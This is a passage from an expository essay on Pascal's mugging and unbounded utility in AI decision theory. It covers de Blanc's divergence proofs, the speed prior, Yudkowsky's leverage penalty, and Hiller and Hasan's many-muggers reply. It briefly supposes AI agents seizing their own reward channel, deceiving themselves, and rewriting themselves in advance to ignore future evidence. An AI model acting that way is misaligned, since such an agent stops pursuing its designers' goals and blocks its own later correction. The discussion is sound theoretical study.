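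AIXI in its usual form doesn't have the problem in the table, because its rewards come from a fixed, limited range and later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1, and the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Then the agent's whole future is worth at most 1, and no mugger can offer it more.

But a Friendly AI is supposed to benefit people, not maximize a reward signal. If the payoff is the number of people living happy lives instead of the reward, it no longer has an upper limit.

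### De Blanc's proof

De Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, worked out the consequences, most simply in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). De Blanc describes a device with a screen and a button for every whole number. When you press a button, the screen shows a number, which is your utility. You have tried a few buttons and want to know the expected utility of pressing button 7, which you haven't tried. Your hypotheses are computer programs that take a button's number and return the number on the screen.

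The proof needs two assumptions. One is that your prior gives every program that fits your observations at least some positive probability that you can compute from the program. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition even though it isn't computable. You can't always find the shortest program that does a given job, but any program you have that does it is at least as long as the shortest one, so its length gives you a minimum for the probability.

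The other assumption is that utility is unbounded and its size never falls below some unbounded computable function. This is true of the device because its utility is just the number on the screen.

We can number all possible programs, starting from 0. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the programs from 0 to n returns for button 7, ignoring those that run forever. B is related to the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 to measure how much a program of a given size can produce before it halts. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n.

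To see why, suppose B exceeded some computable function f only finitely many times. Then, for a large enough constant c, f(n) + c would be greater than B(n) for every n. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, there is a program that finds its own number in the list, m, and returns f(m) + c. This program is one of the programs from 0 to m, so B(m) must be at least f(m) + c. But f(m) + c is greater than B(m), which is a contradiction.

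Next, we turn large numbers into hypotheses about the device. For each program n, one hypothesis is that the buttons you have tried will do what they did before, and every other button will show the number that program n returns for button 7. This hypothesis is legitimate as long as program n halts. Your past observations don't count against it, because it reproduces them exactly.

You can compute a minimum probability for each of these hypotheses. Let q(n) be the largest value of 1 divided by that minimum, among the hypotheses made from programs 0 to n. Since q is computable, B(n) exceeds q(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, the hypothesis made from the program that returned B(n) has a payoff of B(n). This is at least q(n), and q(n) is at least 1 divided by the hypothesis's probability. If the probability is one in a trillion, for example, the payoff is at least a trillion. The probability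 times the payoff is therefore at least 1.

So the sum for button 7 contains infinitely many terms of at least 1 and doesn't converge to a finite value. Because no number on this device is negative, the expected utility is infinite. The same is true of button 8 and every other button you haven't tried. De Blanc concluded that, under such a prior, a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

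*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does, and whose utility depends on the whole endless sequence of their perceptions. De Blanc assumed that for any target, some finite string of perceptions guarantees at least that much utility, whatever comes after it, and that a program can find such a string. The search might get stuck on a candidate whose calculation never finishes, so the program runs every candidate a few steps at a time and takes the first one that succeeds.

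The rest of the proof is much the same, except that the huge payoffs come from environments that repeat everything the agent has perceived so far and then feed it one of these strings. If utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined, like that of the key in the table.

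Subtracting one policy's terms from another's, environment by environment, does not solve this problem. The environments in the proof do cancel out, because they give the same payoff whatever the agent does. But they can easily be changed to give the payoff only if the agent hands over five dollars, and the same argument then produces infinitely many terms of at least 1 in favor of paying. Environments that give the payoff only if the agent keeps the money produce infinitely many terms in favor of keeping it, so the difference between the two choices is undefined as well.

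The agent's calculations no longer favor any option, including paying the mugger, so it isn't exactly his victim. Even if all the totals are infinite rather than undefined, they can't guide a choice, because half of infinity is still infinity, as with Pascal's wager. For example, a coin toss for the right to play the St Petersburg game has the same expected value as playing it for certain.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) avoids this by assigning different infinite values to different gambles, so that a 50% chance of playing a game is worth half as much as playing it for certain. This gives a sensible ranking for games with known odds. It is less clear how it would help an agent whose list of stories has no natural order and whose payoffs outgrow every computable function. Such a ranking also still depends on the remotest possibilities.

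### What the theorem leaves out

De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption might be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. An agent like that would deceive itself given the chance, just as AIXI would seize its own reward channel. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) is an attempt to design a version whose utility depends on the outside world instead.

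Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Yudkowsky's original mugging, because a Friendly AI is supposed to care about the 3↑↑↑↑3 people even though they are in a simulation it will never see. For goals of this type, de Blanc said only that the answer depends on the utility function and that his argument might generalize.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* attempts this. It assumes that the universe is a computer program and that each happy life adds the same amount of value, even if it exactly repeats another. One possible program first reproduces exactly everything you have ever observed, then computes m↑↑↑m for some number m and runs a happy human life that many times.

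Storing your observations takes a huge number of bits, but that number is the same for every m, and specifying m takes only about log₂ m more. The probability therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. It has to fall slightly faster than that, or the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The number of lives is 1 when m is 1, 4 when m is 2, and 3↑↑↑3, the tower of 7.6 trillion threes, when m is 3. Even if the probability fell in proportion to 1/m², you would only be dividing that tower by 9, and the sum would have no finite value.

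This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests that caring about the real world doesn't lessen the problem. Its weak point is the assumption that repeating the same life keeps adding value. Someone who thinks the billionth copy adds nothing can reject this particular program, though the note suggests replacing it with one that searches for better universes and then runs those.

The theorem may not apply to a real robot. If its camera can send only finitely many different images, and it will certainly shut down by some date, then it can have only finitely many histories. One of them must have the highest utility, so a utility function based on perceptions has an upper limit. But that limit might be 3↑↑↑↑3, in which case a mugger could still easily exploit the robot.

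Besides giving up utility functions based on perceptions, de Blanc listed three other ways out. One is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of everything the agent perceives. This has no upper limit, but it grows slowly enough for the expected-utility sum to converge. In de Blanc's sample prior, program number i has a weight of about 2⁻ⁱ, while the complexity of what it produces is at most about log₂ i bits plus a constant. The goal isn't very attractive, though, since an agent with it would look for random static. The agent also couldn't calculate how well it was doing.

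Another option is to give some computable environments a probability of zero, but an agent living in one of them could never learn that it was. A prior that penalizes hypotheses in proportion to their payoffs, as the leverage penalty roughly does, avoids the theorem without setting any probability to zero. Its probabilities shrink as fast as B grows, so they have no computable minimum.

De Blanc thought the simplest approach might be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sums converge, though this doesn't show that an agent ought to have one.

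### When the probabilities don't add up to 1

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) returned to the idea of giving AIXI other goals. They replaced its total reward with a utility function over the whole history of its actions and perceptions. They thought that letting users specify this function might be desirable for AI safety.

To do this, Wyeth and Hutter had to deal with a gap in Solomonoff's method. Some of the programs that AIXI considers make predictions for a while and then stop producing output, and no algorithm can remove them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. In one of their examples, the first bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which adds up to only 1/2.

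People usually interpret the missing half as the chance that the agent dies. You then have to decide how good a history is if it ends there. Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that, for ordinary AIXI, death is equivalent to a reward of zero forever. An agent whose rewards are all negative would therefore try to die.

In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that anyone has sufficiently justified this interpretation. He and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that the history continues but the agent has no idea how. Under the decision rule they study, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation and picks the policy that does best on that assumption.

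Whether the missing probability means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. Suppose it chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, with successive rewards weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Whenever it chooses 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses 1. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because there is no smaller reward. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses 2. The two interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and can be zero, since the worst continuation then gives no reward.

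Neither interpretation solves the problem for unbounded utilities. The environments in de Blanc's proof never stop producing output, so the proof holds however the agent treats the probability of programs that do stop. Wyeth and Hutter's formula for ignorance always gives a finite answer if utility is bounded, but the answer can be infinite if utility is unbounded and never negative.

Their proof that a best policy exists also requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning you can pin down the utility of a history as closely as you like by looking at enough of its beginning. In their setting, an agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, and this makes every continuous utility function bounded. If there were no limit on the utility the agent could still get, at least one of the finitely many possible next steps would also leave the utility without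 a limit. The same would be true at every later step, so following such steps forever would give an endless history whose utility you could never pin down from its beginning, and the function would not be continuous.

For example, suppose an agent gets one point for every step it waits before pressing a button, and nothing if it never presses. Its score has no limit, and it has no best policy, because it could always earn another point by waiting one more step before pressing. Bounding the reward doesn't always fix this. In a similar example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent gets 1 − 1/t for acting at step t, so its reward never reaches 1. It still always does better by waiting one more step, but gets nothing if it waits forever.

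## Can the agent be built to doubt claims of huge influence?

De Blanc's sums diverge because payoffs can grow faster than probabilities shrink. A designer who wants an AI to keep valuing every extra life could therefore look for a prior whose probabilities shrink faster. One candidate lowers the probability of hypotheses that take a lot of computing, and another does the same for hypotheses in which the agent has enormous influence over others.

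### Paying for computing time

The Solomonoff prior depends on a program's length and not on how long it runs. A program that simulates 3↑↑↑↑3 people is short, but it has to run for at least 3↑↑↑↑3 steps, since simulating a person takes at least one. Suppose each doubling of the running time halves the probability, just as each extra bit of length does. A program of K bits that runs for T steps then has a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ × 1/T. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, is a more refined version of this idea.) If the program simulates N people, it adds this much to the expected number of lives:

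2⁻ᴷ × 1/T × N

T is at least as large as N, so the result is at most 2⁻ᴷ, and all these terms sum to at most 1. If the googolplex story takes 452 bits, the stranger's offer is worth at most 10⁻¹³⁶ of a life.

A penalty on memory would have to be harsher, because a program can simulate people one after another in the same space. With S bits of memory, it can go through at most 2ˢ different states before it stops or repeats. Each extra bit of memory would therefore have to halve the probability.

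Neither penalty helps if a huge utility takes comparatively few steps to produce. With de Blanc's device, utility equals the number on the screen, and a machine can print the digits of a googolplex in about a googol steps. A penalty that divides a googolplex by a googol hardly reduces it.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky called such penalties "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether explanations that take more computation are less likely to be true. If they are, the galaxies may be tiny lights on a painted backdrop. Suppose a program for the whole visible universe takes 10⁴⁰ times as many steps as one for the solar system and a backdrop. If the two programs are equally long, the penalty makes the backdrop 10⁴⁰ times more probable. The backdrop's program would have to be about 133 bits longer to cancel that advantage.

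A rough simulation of your own mind also takes exponentially less computation than real quantum physics, so you should suspect that you are in such a simulation and that the other people in it have no minds of their own. A Friendly AI that believed this about itself would see little reason to help people.

Some commenters on the post proposed that the agent treat a threat as less probable the more people it would hurt. Yudkowsky replied that the laws of physics work the same however much harm an event does. Before the first atomic bomb, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by arguing that a fire that would kill so many people must be unlikely.

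### One chance in N

The economist Robin Hanson made a subtler suggestion in the same discussion. He said that disasters that hurt huge numbers of people may not be especially improbable, but they probably have little to do with what any random person claims they can cause. This made no impression on Yudkowsky until another commenter, Michael Vassar, remarked that it was easy to prove, and Yudkowsky began his reply with "Aha!"

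To see the proof, imagine that you don't yet know who you are. There are N people, and one of them has a button that decides the fate of all N. If you are equally likely to be any of them, the chance that you have the button is 1/N.

*Pascal's Muggle* also allows for shared power. Suppose that at most ten occasions settle any person's fate, and that at most ten people's decisions matter on each occasion. Then at most 100 people are responsible for any one fate. In a population of P, at most 100 × P/X people can each be responsible for the fates of X people, so your chance of being one of them is at most 100/X.

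This is the leverage penalty. It doesn't make huge populations improbable, only your having power over one.

The counting fails if there are infinitely many people. You could number them, put the first person in charge of the first X people, the second in charge of the next X, and so on, so that everybody had power over X people. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a theory of rationality shouldn't depend on whether cosmologists currently think the universe is infinite. Yudkowsky limited his version to finite networks of causes, and suggested that if problems arise only when infinity is involved, infinity itself may be the cause.

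The penalty also depends on what you count. Bostrom's mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days to Pascal himself, so there are no other people to count. But Pascal meets the mugger on only one of those days, so counting days gives a penalty of about 1 in 10¹⁸. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* raises the harder case of a world full of beings that can suffer but can't act. If you assume only that you are a random agent, you could never have been one of them, so the penalty doesn't apply. Yudkowsky's argument also works for "causal nodes", meaning anything that takes part in causes and effects. That would cover these beings, but also paperclips, and it is much odder to think that you might have been a paperclip.

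### Why the agent needs both penalties

Now combine the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. A hypothesis of K bits in which you alone decide the fate of N people has a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ × 1/N, so its contribution to the expected number of lives is

2⁻ᴷ × 1/N × N = 2⁻ᴷ

N drops out, and the sum converges. Suppose the stranger's story takes 432 bits if he offers a googol lives and 452 bits if he offers a googolplex. The first offer is then worth about 10⁻¹³⁰ of a life and the second about 10⁻¹³⁶, so raising the offer makes it slightly less attractive.

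With the leverage penalty alone, every possible N would contribute 1/N × N = 1 to the expected payoff, and there are infinitely many values of N. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with someone who gives the mugger's promise a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so that five dollars buys one expected life. This person then offers a penny to save 3↑↑↑3/500 people instead. The probability of that is 500/3↑↑↑3, so the penny also buys one expected life.

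*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the penalty on a claim's probability should be exactly proportional to the promised payoff. If probabilities shrink more slowly than payoffs grow, the mugger can always win by promising more. If they shrink faster, he can replace a demand for $20 with 2,000 demands for a penny, each with a smaller and more believable promise. An agent that would refuse the single deal may accept the small ones.

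The whistling customer example shows that a proportional penalty has the second weakness too. Under this penalty, each small promise is worth as much as the big one, so 2,000 small promises together look 2,000 times as good. The designer can avoid this by applying the penalty to the total number of people the mugger could let you affect, however he divides them into offers. This fits Hanson's reasoning that being in a position to affect so many people is itself unlikely.

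Yudkowsky also asked what the world would have to be like for this prior to be accurate. His best guess started from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe would have an amount of reality that halves with every bit of its complexity and is divided among everything in it. He gave this quantity the deliberately silly name "magical reality fluid" so that he wouldn't mistake his confusion for a solution.

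### When the sky opens

A prior of one in a googolplex is hard to overcome, even when the evidence should be enough. The title of Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle" borrows J. K. Rowling's word for people without magic to describe an agent that can't recognize a miracle.

The mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse, citing the leverage penalty. His clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. You still refuse, because you are willing to believe that he is a Matrix Lord but not that he will save a googolplex people if you pay.

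The mugger can't change your mind, because overcoming your prior would take evidence that favored his claim by 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ to one, which is more than a googol bits. Your eyes send your brain about 100 megabits a second, of which about one megabit gets through the first stage of processing. Yudkowsky estimates that a lifetime of this input could never favor a hypothesis by more than 10 to the power of 10²⁶ to one. His assumptions, a century at one megabit a second with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, give only about 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁶ to one. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves at random to fake the scene than that the offer was real, so in practice you might as well have given the offer a probability of zero.

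A few days after the mugger gives up, a colleague at the physics institute where you work shows you a theory of dark energy. Her equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. But you work out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy for computing and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we blow ourselves up first, so everyone now alive would have a share in deciding their fate. The prior probability of having that much influence is about one in a googolplex, so you tell her that the equations must be wrong.

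This is a much more serious fault than refusing to pay a wizard, because a Friendly AI needs to get physics right.

You could accept the equations and conclude instead that something will prevent those people from existing, whatever we do. This would avoid the leverage penalty, which applies only if we can affect them. But then an AI would be certain that humanity's future is small, just because a large one would make the present too important.

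### Being an Earthling

The penalty is less drastic for numbers that fit inside the visible universe. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that, because global warming will affect so many future people, we would have to start out believing that our chance of being able to do anything about it is one in hundreds of billions or trillions. But ordinary evidence can supply the 40 bits needed to overcome odds of one in a trillion.

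Yudkowsky works through a far more extreme case, humanity's influence over the whole future. He supposes that there are no aliens, and that we could eventually turn the galaxies within reach into about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, for no more than a century or so each. If they share responsibility for that future, and up to ten occasions can settle each fate, the prior probability of being one of them is about

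10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

To overcome that 226-bit improbability, you need experiences that are 10⁶⁸ times more probable if you are an early human on Earth than if you are someone else. Ordinary observations, such as what you see when you look around the room, are enough. If only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries contain experiences like yours, the likelihood ratio is about 10⁶⁹. To then believe that you are one of the 10,000 people who do most to save that future, you need only about 23 more bits of evidence.

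All of this assumes that things are as they appear. If our descendants run 10²⁰ simulations of early Earth for every real one, you are probably in a simulation and have much less influence. Yudkowsky points out that the leverage penalty requires only that your experiences be about as rare as the influence you think you have, not that you believe you are in a simulation.

With a googolplex people, this is impossible. Huge numbers of them would hallucinate a mugger and a hole in the sky by chance, and they would vastly outnumber anyone who had really met one. So the Muggle's doubt about the mugger has some merit. The same reasoning is harder to accept when it means rejecting evidence from a telescope.

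### A billion lives for five dollars

Yudkowsky noticed later that an agent with a leverage penalty might pay anyway. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 people, and you give this a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Then the sky opens. That morning, you would have put the chance of seeing such a thing at less than one in a billion, so you multiply your probability by a billion:

10⁹/3↑↑↑3 × 3↑↑↑3 = 10⁹ lives

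You tell the mugger that the probability of his story is "so tiny that God couldn't find it with an electron microscope", but you still give him the five dollars.

At least this agent reacts to evidence in exact proportion to its strength. It would react the same way if the mugger had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 people, so he could no longer gain anything by naming a bigger number and would have to produce stronger evidence.

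But the calculation leaves out the complexity penalty, which Yudkowsky says the agent needs. If the story takes about 450 bits to describe, the expected value of saving the billion lives falls to roughly 10⁻¹²⁷ of a life, and the agent keeps its money even though the sky is burning. It would pay only if the evidence outweighed those 450 bits as well.

Yudkowsky was uneasy even about the simpler version. He didn't like the idea of handing over money while claiming to be almost infinitely sure that it would do no good.

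### "You turned into a cat"

He thought he would react differently. Before the miracle, he would refuse to pay and accept that this implied a probability of around 1 in 3↑↑↑3. He did not accept that an equal chance of killing people would cancel the chance of saving them. After the miracle, he would pay, admit that his prior had been wrong, and listen carefully to what the mugger said about it.

The mugger then argues that if a hole in the sky would convince you, the probability you now assign to his claim can't be as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3, because no hole in the sky is strong enough evidence to overcome that. He concludes that your probability must be at least 1 in 10 to the power of 10²⁶, and that you should pay now, without waiting for a miracle.

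Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent, and defends it by pointing out that nobody has unlimited computing power. Suppose you give a mathematical statement X a probability of 50%. Someone then shows you a lemma Y, which is clearly true and clearly implies X. You now give "X and Y" a probability of 90%, which is more than you gave X alone. Your first answer was a mistake, and you corrected it by noticing what your axioms already implied, without learning any new facts about the world.

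Yudkowsky thinks a miracle should affect an agent in a similar way. Suppose you gave a hypothesis a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and then you see evidence that favors it by 10¹⁰ to one. Ordinary updating would take you to 10⁻⁹⁰. But evidence that misleading should turn up about once in ten billion days, so you more likely misjudged the evidence or the prior, and you should reconsider both. He insists that you do this only when you actually see the evidence, not when somebody asks you to imagine it.

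That last condition is hard to defend. Suppose you put the chance of seeing the sky open tomorrow at one in a trillion, and you know that if you saw it, you would give the mugger's story a one in a thousand chance of being true. Then you should give the story at least a one in 10¹⁵ chance today. Since you have already worked this out, you can't justify ignoring the result by citing a lack of computing power.

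An AI might also prevent itself from changing its mind later. If the sky ever seems to open and a mugger seems able to save 3↑↑↑3 people, the AI is almost certainly hallucinating, by its present calculations. It would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself now to ignore such experiences.

Yudkowsky called this part of his proposal "formally a tad underspecified". A programmer would need to know which surprises should make the AI reconsider. Improbability alone can't be the test, because every long series of coin tosses has a result that was wildly improbable beforehand. Yudkowsky limited the rule to facts "distinguished enough to be written down in advance", but he gave no algorithm for identifying them. He also didn't say what the new prior should be. He offered the two penalties and the change of mind as his best idea so far for an AI's prior. He first described the problem as "semi-open"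 and later changed that to "wide-open".

It is also doubtful that people who refuse the mugger are applying a leverage penalty. Suppose that after opening the sky he adds that, if his offer is honest, a certain long shot will win tomorrow's horse race. Plenty of people would put a few dollars on the horse. Someone who thought the offer had a probability of 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 of being honest would have no reason to bet.

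Refusing at first and paying after the miracle makes sense for a more ordinary reason. If you pay anyone who tells you a story, more people will come to you with stories. But a man who can tear open the sky has easier ways to get five dollars, so he probably isn't lying for the money. This reasoning isn't enough for an unbounded expected-utility maximizer, because without a leverage penalty, a remote chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people outweighs the losses from any number of swindles. To make the argument work, you would also have to count your policy's effects on other worlds, including those where agents like you make the same choice.

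### Copies of yourself

Hanson's argument assumes that you are a random person, who is unlikely to be the one with influence over so many others. But suppose you have 3↑↑↑3 copies, and a Matrix Lord plans to visit just one and kill all the rest unless that copy pays him. The copies think alike, so you are choosing a policy for all of them. One copy is certain to meet him, so there is no unlikely coincidence to penalize.

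The obvious answer is to compare this with a much more probable world that also contains 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, but where the only muggers are frauds, who approach perhaps one copy in ten billion. If your policy is to pay, an enormous number of copies lose five dollars each, which outweighs the tiny chance of saving the others.

The post *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* extends this exchange by considering a series of possible worlds. The first has (3↑↑↑3)² copies, of whom 3↑↑↑3 meet honest Matrix Lords, each controlling the fates of 3↑↑↑3 others. Taking this world into account, you should pay. Adding an equally large world with only frauds means you shouldn't, a still larger world makes paying right again, and so on forever. The post compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. The leverage penalty stops you from expecting to be special, but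 it gives no reason to think the expected number of people is finite.

It also depends on a disputed view about what your own existence tells you. Under a rival view, the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for worlds with more people, in proportion to their population. A world of N people then gets N times the weight, which exactly cancels your 1/N chance of being the special one. The post supports this view with a bet. It is equally likely that one person or two people exist, and everyone may bet that there are two. If you care equally about everyone's winnings, you should be willing to risk up to twice what you could win, since two people win if the bet is right and only one loses if it is wrong.

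The sums would converge if something like Yudkowsky's reality fluid existed, so that all experience added up to a fixed total. If your share of that total is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, nobody can control more than 10¹⁰⁰ times your share. A mugger who claims more is implying that your share is smaller than you thought. But the post finds no strong reason to believe that such a total exists, and says it is wrong to value people by an invented one.

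### Is it dogmatic?

Critics call priors of this type dogmatic. You are supposed to work out what is probably true and then decide what to do, but here somebody dislikes a decision and changes the probabilities to avoid it. That looks like motivated reasoning. An AI built this way would disbelieve certain things only because believing them would be inconvenient.

The best defense of dogmatic priors is that Occam's razor has no better foundation. Suppose you start out thinking that all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 coin tosses are equally likely. Even after 99 heads in a row, you would still put the chance of heads on the next toss at 1/2. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, you have to start by favoring simple patterns. You can't justify this by saying that simple patterns have worked in the past, because that argument assumes that the past is a guide to the future. You adopt the razor because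 you couldn't learn without it. In the same way, a defender of these priors adopts the leverage penalty because an agent that puts no limit on the value of lives couldn't decide anything without it, so if the world doesn't fit the prior, the agent would have failed either way.

This is a fair reply to the charge of motivated reasoning, but the two assumptions respond differently to evidence. An agent that favors simple hypotheses can still discover that the world is complicated if it gets one bit of evidence for each bit of complexity, whereas an agent with a leverage penalty can't discover that it has power over a googolplex people, however long it looks. If its prior also rules out infinite payoffs, it could spend a million years in Heaven and still be certain that Heaven will end. The defense also works only if the value of lives has no limit, since an agent with a bounded utility function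 can make decisions without such a prior.

A leverage penalty doesn't rule out every long shot. Suppose an agent has accepted, on good evidence, that 10⁸⁰ lives depend on what it does. It can save a billion people for certain, or toss a fair coin 233 times and save all 10⁸⁰ if every toss lands heads. The chance of that is about 1 in 10⁷⁰, so the gamble saves about seven billion lives in expectation, more than the certain billion, and the agent takes it. The penalty won't stop it, because the agent has already accepted that it has this much influence and knows the odds of the tosses. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every rule for choosing between gambles like these has some consequence that is hard to accept.

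## Should the agent treat the mugger's words as evidence?

A leverage penalty makes an agent disbelieve the mugger before he speaks. The agent could instead ask what his words are evidence for. Perhaps a stranger's claim that he can grant 10¹⁸ happy days doesn't make those days any more likely, or perhaps they are just as likely if the agent keeps its money. If either is true, an agent could maximize expected utility, with no limit on how much it values extra days, and still refuse to pay.

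### Would a wizard need ten livres?

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the end of Bostrom's dialogue so that Pascal resists the mugger more. One of their points is that a being who can grant quadrillions of days of bliss would have little reason to want the contents of a wallet, whereas ordinary thieves often want them. So when a man claims magic powers and also asks for your money, his request is evidence that he has no powers.

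Suppose real Operators of the Seventh Dimension are 1,000 times less likely than crooks to ask for wallets in alleys. If Pascal hadn't already allowed for this, his probability that the mugger will deliver drops from one in 10¹⁶ to one in 10¹⁹. The promised 10¹⁸ days are then worth a tenth of a day in expectation, and he keeps his wallet. But the mugger can make the deal as good as before by multiplying his promise by 1,000.

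To resist the mugger, Pascal has to doubt him more as the promised payoff grows. The philosopher Peter Baumann suggested that Pascal should. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount, so if he has it at all, a bigger promise isn't much harder to keep.

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries Baumann's approach anyway. He refuses to name one probability for every possible promise, and instead gives the mugger a formula. The chance of actually receiving x days of bliss, if the mugger promises x days, is

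1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

A promise of x days is worth less than a millionth of a day, however large x is. Pascal also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ. He adds up all the possibilities and values the deal at about two billionths of a day.

The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. The 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ, so each large value of x now adds nearly a millionth of a day, and the sum grows without limit. Pascal can divide the sum by 10¹⁸ because he doubts that the colleagues exist, but it still grows without limit. A new formula that shrinks exponentially would work, but his only reason for choosing it would be that he doesn't want to pay, and the Boss may have more colleagues.

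### Worse than St Petersburg

Pascal complains that he has seen this trick before, in the St Petersburg game. Hiller and Hasan think the mugging is a deeper problem. A casino offering that game has to provide a coin and convince you that it can pay. If you suspect that it can't, as Jeffrey did, you have a reason not to play. The mugger doesn't have to show Pascal anything, because Pascal's calculation already includes the chance that the mugger is lying. Money also becomes less useful the more you have, while the mugger can offer whatever you value without limit.

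The mugging is also much harder to avoid. You have to find a casino to play the St Petersburg game, but the mugger could make a standing offer that you can accept at any moment. You could even imagine that the next person you talk to is secretly the mugger and will reward you for handing over your wallet without being asked.

This last difference is the most convincing. Hájek and Smithson reply to Jeffrey that a casino doesn't have to prove it can pay either, but you can at least stay away from one.

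### Many muggers

As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a stranger asks him how likely it is that one of the mugger's colleagues would give him 10¹⁸ days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own story is outlandish too, and Pascal sees no reason to think the colleague's gift is less likely.

Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. They think the mugger tricks you by drawing attention to the wild possibilities on only one side of the choice. After he mentions a huge reward for paying, you include it in your calculation but leave out the equally wild rewards for refusing. If you include both, they cancel, leaving only the certain loss of 10 livres.

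This doesn't let you ignore every small probability. A single drive has a slight chance of making climate change worse and an even smaller chance of making things better. The two don't cancel, so Pascal has to count the difference. In the mugger's next example, he might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these possibilities is absurdly improbable, but walking away makes every one of them less likely and no opposing possibility offsets that, so Pascal quickly backs away.

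He also decides to talk to the people in St Petersburg again. If he tossed even fifty heads in a row there, he would suspect that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation. In that case, he might be just as likely to get the prize however the coin landed.

### Does the balance have to be exact?

Let a be the probability that you receive N days of bliss if you pay, and b the probability that you receive them if you refuse. If the wallet is worth one day, the expected gain from paying is

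(a − b) × N − 1

For Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days, the agent should refuse as long as a is no more than 10⁻¹⁸ above b. For a googolplex days, a and b have to agree to about a googol decimal places for refusal to be right.

In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky asked why anyone would expect an AI to find the mugger equally likely to do what he promised and to do the opposite. The AI would calculate each probability from its prior and the evidence, which includes the mugger's words, and would have no wish to make them equal. One commenter pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that the mugger has an obvious motive to lie. That motive makes him less believable, but the problem remains if the AI thinks he is even very slightly more likely to do what he promised than to do the opposite.

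The mugger's words might also tip the balance against paying. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* noted that they bring other strange hypotheses to mind, such as that he is an evil tempter who punishes anyone who accepts. But the AI still wouldn't behave sensibly. If the stakes are 3↑↑↑↑3 lives and the balance tips against paying by even one part in a googolplex, the AI will refuse to pay and will also spend everything it owns to prevent anyone from moving five dollars from its pocket to the mugger's.

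Hiller and Hasan concede that some of these possibilities may be more likely than others "in some objective sense", but they claim that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to favor one side. That claim is reasonable for a person, who can't estimate anything to a googol decimal places. It doesn't help an AI that calculates its probabilities from a formula. You could program the AI to treat two probabilities as equal whenever it can't give a good reason for the difference, but then it would no longer be following the classical decision theory that Hiller and Hasan set out to save.

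They also apply cancellation to endless lists of possibilities, by pairing each story in which paying brings a reward with an equally good story in which refusing does. This is risky if the sums are infinite, as they are in de Blanc's proof. Suppose every story on both lists is worth one expected day. If you pair each story with the one in the same position on the other list, nothing is left over. But if you pair the second story for paying with the first for refusing, the third with the second and so on, the first story for paying has no partner, and paying comes out a day ahead. You could also leave a thousand stories over on either side, and the lists alone give no reason to prefer one pairing to another.

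### Three five-star reviews

Karnofsky objected to how people estimate expected values. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the 200 reviews, although ranking by average would put the new restaurant first.

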